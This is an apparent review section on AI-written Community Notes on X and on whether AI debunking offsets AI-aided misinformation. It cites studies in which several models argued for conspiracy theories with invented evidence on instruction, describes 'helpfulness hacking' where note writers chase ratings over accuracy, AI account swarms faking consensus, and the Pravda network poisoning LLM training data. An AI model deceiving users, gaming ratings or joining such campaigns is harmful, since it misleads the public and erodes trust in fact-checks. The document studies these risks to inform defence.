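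Most of this output seems to add to human work rather than replace it. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human-written proposal and 30% had no AI-written one. The number of notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. However, if AI still wrote at least 52% of them in September 2026, the number written by humans must have fallen by at least 11%. Some people may have stopped writing notes on posts where an AI writer had already proposed a good one.

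### Notes that humans and AI write together

Collaborative Notes are meant to combine AI's speed with human knowledge. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate it and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts by early May 2026.

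Final versions scored higher for helpfulness than first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged a note's main claim were among the most useful. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, because Grok is more likely to replace poorly rated drafts, and an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. X stores each revision as a separate note, which may lower the figure, but the rate per post could still be no higher than about 3%. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Collaborative notes may also cover harder or less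 popular posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note.

### Whether helpful notes are accurate

A helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is true, and the large studies of AI notes measure how people rate them. Wu and colleagues found that raters of health notes frequently mistake fluent writing for accuracy. In a test on 1,200 health notes, the 2026 version of *Beyond the Crowd* also found that notes produced with its LLM system were more accurate than human ones, so a fluent note can also be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before X allowed AI writers.

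Li and Bakker's data are somewhat reassuring about accuracy, though only indirectly. Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note could say why, and they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). They complained less about bias and poor sources in AI notes than in human ones. The complaint that most distinguished AI notes was that they were unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes). R Street describes an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke.

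AI writers also make factual errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes notes that implied Donald Trump was no longer president. Raters rejected them. In another note, the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle wrongly claimed that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. That note never reached helpful status, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted.

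A system trained to win good ratings could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that it could get worse as LLMs become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. The risk is practical because X trained one of the Community Writer's two models on data about which notes people had found helpful, and the quota also rewards notes that people find helpful.

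Li and colleagues' main reply is that people with different viewpoints still decide which notes X shows. They also propose giving raters AI tools, such as one model that argues against a note and another that argues for it, and adjusting the algorithm so that polished writing doesn't count for too much. The Community Writer has its own safeguards, such as a model that checks whether the cited source contains the same picture when a note claims that a picture is out of context. Requiring agreement across viewpoints should work well against partisan slant, because one side has a reason to notice it, but it offers less protection against mistakes that neither side has the knowledge or motive to catch.

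### Too few raters

AI can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. Li and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025 and suggested screening notes before people see them and reusing approved notes when a claim recurs. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the 10 ratings they effectively needed. To make better use of ratings, Miller and colleagues' approach is to avoid posts that few people will see and delete failing notes early. Of the ratings given to Community Writer notes, 29% go to notes that reach helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by X's top-rated writers.

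R Street proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that about 6,200 more AI notes would have reached helpful status if raters had reviewed the 7,040 that lacked attention. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes neglected notes would do as well as those that attracted raters on their own.

More ratings also won't help where people disagree about the facts. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* finds that notes on political posts often have trouble getting the required agreement. AI writers may reduce this problem. In R Street's data, 15.8% of their political notes reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones, although the AI and human notes weren't all on the same posts.

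The number of human contributors could also shrink. Indicator found that people were 5% more likely to write another note if X published their first. If AI notes replace human ones, fewer people will get that encouragement. Miller and colleagues argue that contributors may be more likely to stay if X publishes more of the notes they rate.

### X's control over the largest writer

X sets the rules for Community Notes and also runs the AI writer that produces more than half of the notes shown. Indicator criticizes the program's dependence on a few automated accounts, whose topics and language depend on how their operators set them up. R Street warns that a small group of operators could introduce a consistent slant, or sharply reduce the number of notes by leaving. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the program, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people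 value them.

Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer has no special privileges. It uses the same public interface as other AI writers, has the same entry checks and quota, and depends on the same human ratings. X has published the writer's code, the scoring algorithm and the ratings data, so outsiders can check for favoritism. This is a strong answer to the charge that X secretly promotes its own notes. But competitors may not be able to match the writer, because it uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, and X prohibits outside developers from using its content to train a frontier model. Publishing the code also doesn't prevent one model's blind spots from affecting a large share of notes.

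Professional fact-checkers see AI note writers as a supplement to their own work. Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers, and many welcomed help with drafting notes and finding earlier fact-checks but did not want AI to publish without human oversight. They worried that AI would invent sources and misread local politics and language, and they thought experts should handle complex or high-stakes claims. R Street found that AI note writers often cite news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact. They would have less to draw on if platforms treated Community Notes as a reason to stop paying for professional fact-checking, as Meta has done in the United States.

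## Do the defensive uses offset what AI gives to people who spread falsehoods?

LLMs can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. This is part of offensive uplift, the extra help that AI gives to people who want to spread falsehoods. In experiments with undecided people, most LLMs were about as effective at misleading people as at correcting them, unless their instructions or training kept them truthful. Outside experiments, whether the defensive uses offset this uplift depends largely on how many people each side reaches, which researchers know far less about.

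### Arguing for and against the same theories

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments with 3,996 Americans, which Costello and colleagues report in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned participants to talk with an LLM that argued either against the theory (debunking) or for it (which they call "bunking"). Using undecided people for both makes the comparison fair, because believers and skeptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

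In the first experiment, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o. Even with OpenAI's safeguards in place, it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the bunking conversations. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9.

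The third experiment instructed the model to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The share of the model's bunking claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

Part of this improvement came from the model failing to follow its instructions. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it while laying out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. In a comparison limited to cases where the model would follow either instruction, debunking was ahead by only about 3 points, with an error range that nearly reached zero. A truth constraint also works only if the person running the model wants it, so developers can use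 it, but it doesn't protect against someone who sets up a chatbot to mislead.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations, xAI's Grok 4 in 94%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. Of its bunking claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini.

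GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist instructions to mislead. The other three models show that companies had not made such resistance standard, although later versions may behave differently.

### Advantages for the truth

Debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Bunking more often left people thinking a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

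The effects of bunking were also reversible. After the final belief rating, everyone in the bunking group had a second conversation, in which an LLM rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left people 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. But people misled by a hostile chatbot would rarely have any of the advantages these participants had. The correction came within minutes, participants had just learned that the AI might have deceived them, and the correcting model had the whole earlier conversation to work from.

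*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced their reasoning even when they had received a warning about AI-generated information. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but only a warning and a debunking together removed it.

The truth had its largest advantage in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would probably post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Bunking raised the share who would post in favor by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and about 4 with Gemini,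 but none of these increases was statistically significant.

Debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when it did not reduce their belief in it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, but the same effect on real posts would limit the spread of misinformation, because some new believers would not pass the theory on.

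Participants showed little sign of noticing that they were being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than the debunking AI's. This may be because it is more pleasant to hear that a suspicion is right than that it is wrong.

### Misleading people with accurate facts

Bunking still raised belief under the truth constraint, although few of the model's claims were false. In the first three experiments, the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. A model can raise belief without false claims by selecting suggestive facts, leaving out context or combining true statements so that they imply something false.

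People misled others with true statements long before LLMs. In American University's *3 Minutes on Conspiracy Theories*, Costello gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The vaccine probably didn't cause the death, but millions of people saw the story. A fact-checker who takes claims one at a time would find nothing false in that headline. Community Notes are better suited to this problem in principle, since they can supply missing context without calling a post false.

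A model can also be persuasive without being accurate, even when nobody asks it to lie. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs that tried to change their minds. The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

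The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training one group of models for persuasion also made them slightly less accurate.

The false claims seem to have been a byproduct of this approach rather than the reason it worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that lying has no special persuasive power, which is mildly good news. But the false claims are still a concern for defenders, because the chatbot in the original debunking study was almost entirely accurate and a version tuned to be as persuasive as possible might not be.

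### A break-even calculation

The results of the bunking experiments allow a rough estimate of how many debunking conversations would cancel out one bunking conversation:

debunking conversations needed = average rise from bunking / average fall from debunking

| Model | Rise from bunking (points) | Fall from debunking (points) | Debunking conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
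| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 0.6 |

The table omits GPT-5.2 because its bunking conversations lowered belief, so there was no increase for debunking to offset. The figures for the first two versions of GPT-4o are too close to 1 to show whether bunking or debunking had the larger effect.

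Above all, the calculation assumes that debunking conversations are as easy to bring about as bunking ones. Suppose someone uses the standard GPT-4o to hold 10,000 bunking conversations, and only 1,000 debunking conversations take place. Bunking adds 119,000 belief points in total, and debunking removes 12,900, or about 11% of what bunking added. If the bunking model were under a truth constraint and each debunking conversation lowered belief by 11.0 points, the figure would still be about 24%. A tenfold difference in the number of conversations therefore matters more than any difference between the models in the table.

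The calculation also treats belief points as interchangeable between people. If bunking persuades one person and debunking corrects another, the average stays the same but the first person is still misled. All the participants were undecided, so the figures may not apply to firm believers or skeptics.

Finally, the calculation assumes that both effects last equally long. In the original debunking study, the effect lasted for two months, but the bunking experiments could not measure persistence because all participants received a correction before leaving. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If bunking faded that much and debunking did not fade, the figure for the standard GPT-4o would drop from 0.9 to between 0.3 and 0.4.

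### Why attackers might reach more people

People have to choose to take part in a debunking dialogue, and those who most need one may be the least willing. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to recruit people for a conversation about politics by showing 8,253 Facebook and Instagram users an ad offering $1 to talk with a chatbot. Only 73 conversations, fewer than one per 100 people who saw the ad, reached a second statement from the user.

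Attackers who depend on chatbot conversations would also struggle to reach many people. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video ad, but that chatbots are much harder to scale up. Even the cost advantage is doubtful, because they assume that ads have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The median expert they surveyed put the figure for ads at 14%, which would lower the cost of ads to about $7 per voter.

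Attackers have ways around the recruitment problem that honest defenders lack. They can hide their purpose, pretend to be human and post where people are already talking. They also choose the target and the timing, and the hours after a shocking event suit them best because reliable fact-checks and most Community Notes come later. Researchers have measured these delays, but the claim that AI lets attackers exploit them more than before is still largely an assumption.

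There is firmer evidence that attackers can avoid the big AI companies' safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues optimized a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, for persuasion. Its effect rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, enough to match or exceed an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If OpenAI's newest model refuses to mislead people, an attacker can use another one. However, this finding concerns persuasive power, and the attacker would still need an audience.

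Coordinated AI accounts might fake a consensus. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article that *Science* published in 2026, describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, vary their style and adapt to people's reactions. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd of apparently independent voices carries more weight than one account repeating itself. Pennycook and Rand, who helped run the debunking experiments, co-wrote the article with 20 others.

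Schroeder and colleagues also explain why friendly swarms could not simply cancel out hostile ones. Social media often rewards outrage and fear more than careful correction, and honest defenders can't use deception or impersonation. If defenders flooded a platform with AI accounts, they would crowd out human voices and add to the problem. They therefore recommend clearly labeled AI corrections only where someone has detected and verified manipulation.

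Swarms could also attack the defensive tools. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training LLMs. If the method works, chatbots could repeat the network's claims to people who ask them for a fact-check.

The evidence for most of this is thin, and Schroeder and colleagues call their claims about harm "conditional". Their main historical example suggests that the main weakness of earlier campaigns was their limited reach. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the cost and labor limits on such operations. That is plausible, but making content more cheaply does not by itself bring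 a larger audience.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) offers a small test of the fake-consensus argument. In the study, 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. But three opponents can also present more arguments than one, so the effect may not come from the agents' agreement alone. Some participants suspected coordination and held on to their original view more firmly, so a swarm would have to seem independent as well as numerous.

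### Why reach might favor the defense

Skeptics of the threat argue that supply never limited the spread of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, note that misinformation was already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of it. If demand is the limit, most of the additional misinformation that AI produces will go unread.

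Simon, Altay and Mercier add that AI can improve reliable content too. Since people see far more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the overall balance in misinformation's favor. Their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

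Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't panic yet*, arguing that the predicted wave of AI manipulation did not arrive and that mass persuasion is hard with any technology. They cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

This evidence about people's media habits is the best available on reach, and it makes a flood of AI-written articles or posts less worrying, but it is a weaker guide to conversations. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that chatbots might build relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative." The bunking experiments have since shown that a chatbot can create belief in people who were not looking for it, but they did not show that attackers can get people to talk to one.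 Later evidence supports the skeptics on personalization, which Hackenburg and colleagues found added less than 1 percentage point to an argument's effect.

People are also already asking chatbots about claims they have seen. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes X users asking Grok whether air-conditioning companies mark up refrigerant by 1,000% to 2,000%, and whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates want to eliminate livestock by 2030. Nobody had to recruit these users, which removes much of the difficulty that Chen and colleagues found.

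Dan Williams, quoted in Roper's (2026) *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, argues more broadly that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and that LLMs are shifting it back. Matthews similarly argues in *Pro-social media* that chatbots trained on much the same text converge on one view of reality, and often keep to it even when users don't want to hear it. This can work as a defense against misinformation even if the companies don't intend it to.

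Researchers have measured the number of fact-check requests and the effect of individual fact-checks, but the effect on public opinion as a whole has only been inferred. Chatbots don't correct people equally well on every topic, as the scripted questions about conspiracy theories showed. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) sets Williams's argument beside reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to reinforce a user's delusions.

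The companies that run popular chatbots could also use this reach to mislead people. Costello and colleagues warn that if the designers of a search engine, tutor or companion app instructed its model to mislead users, the model would probably comply and succeed. Users would already be asking the model questions, so the company would not need to recruit anyone or simulate a crowd.
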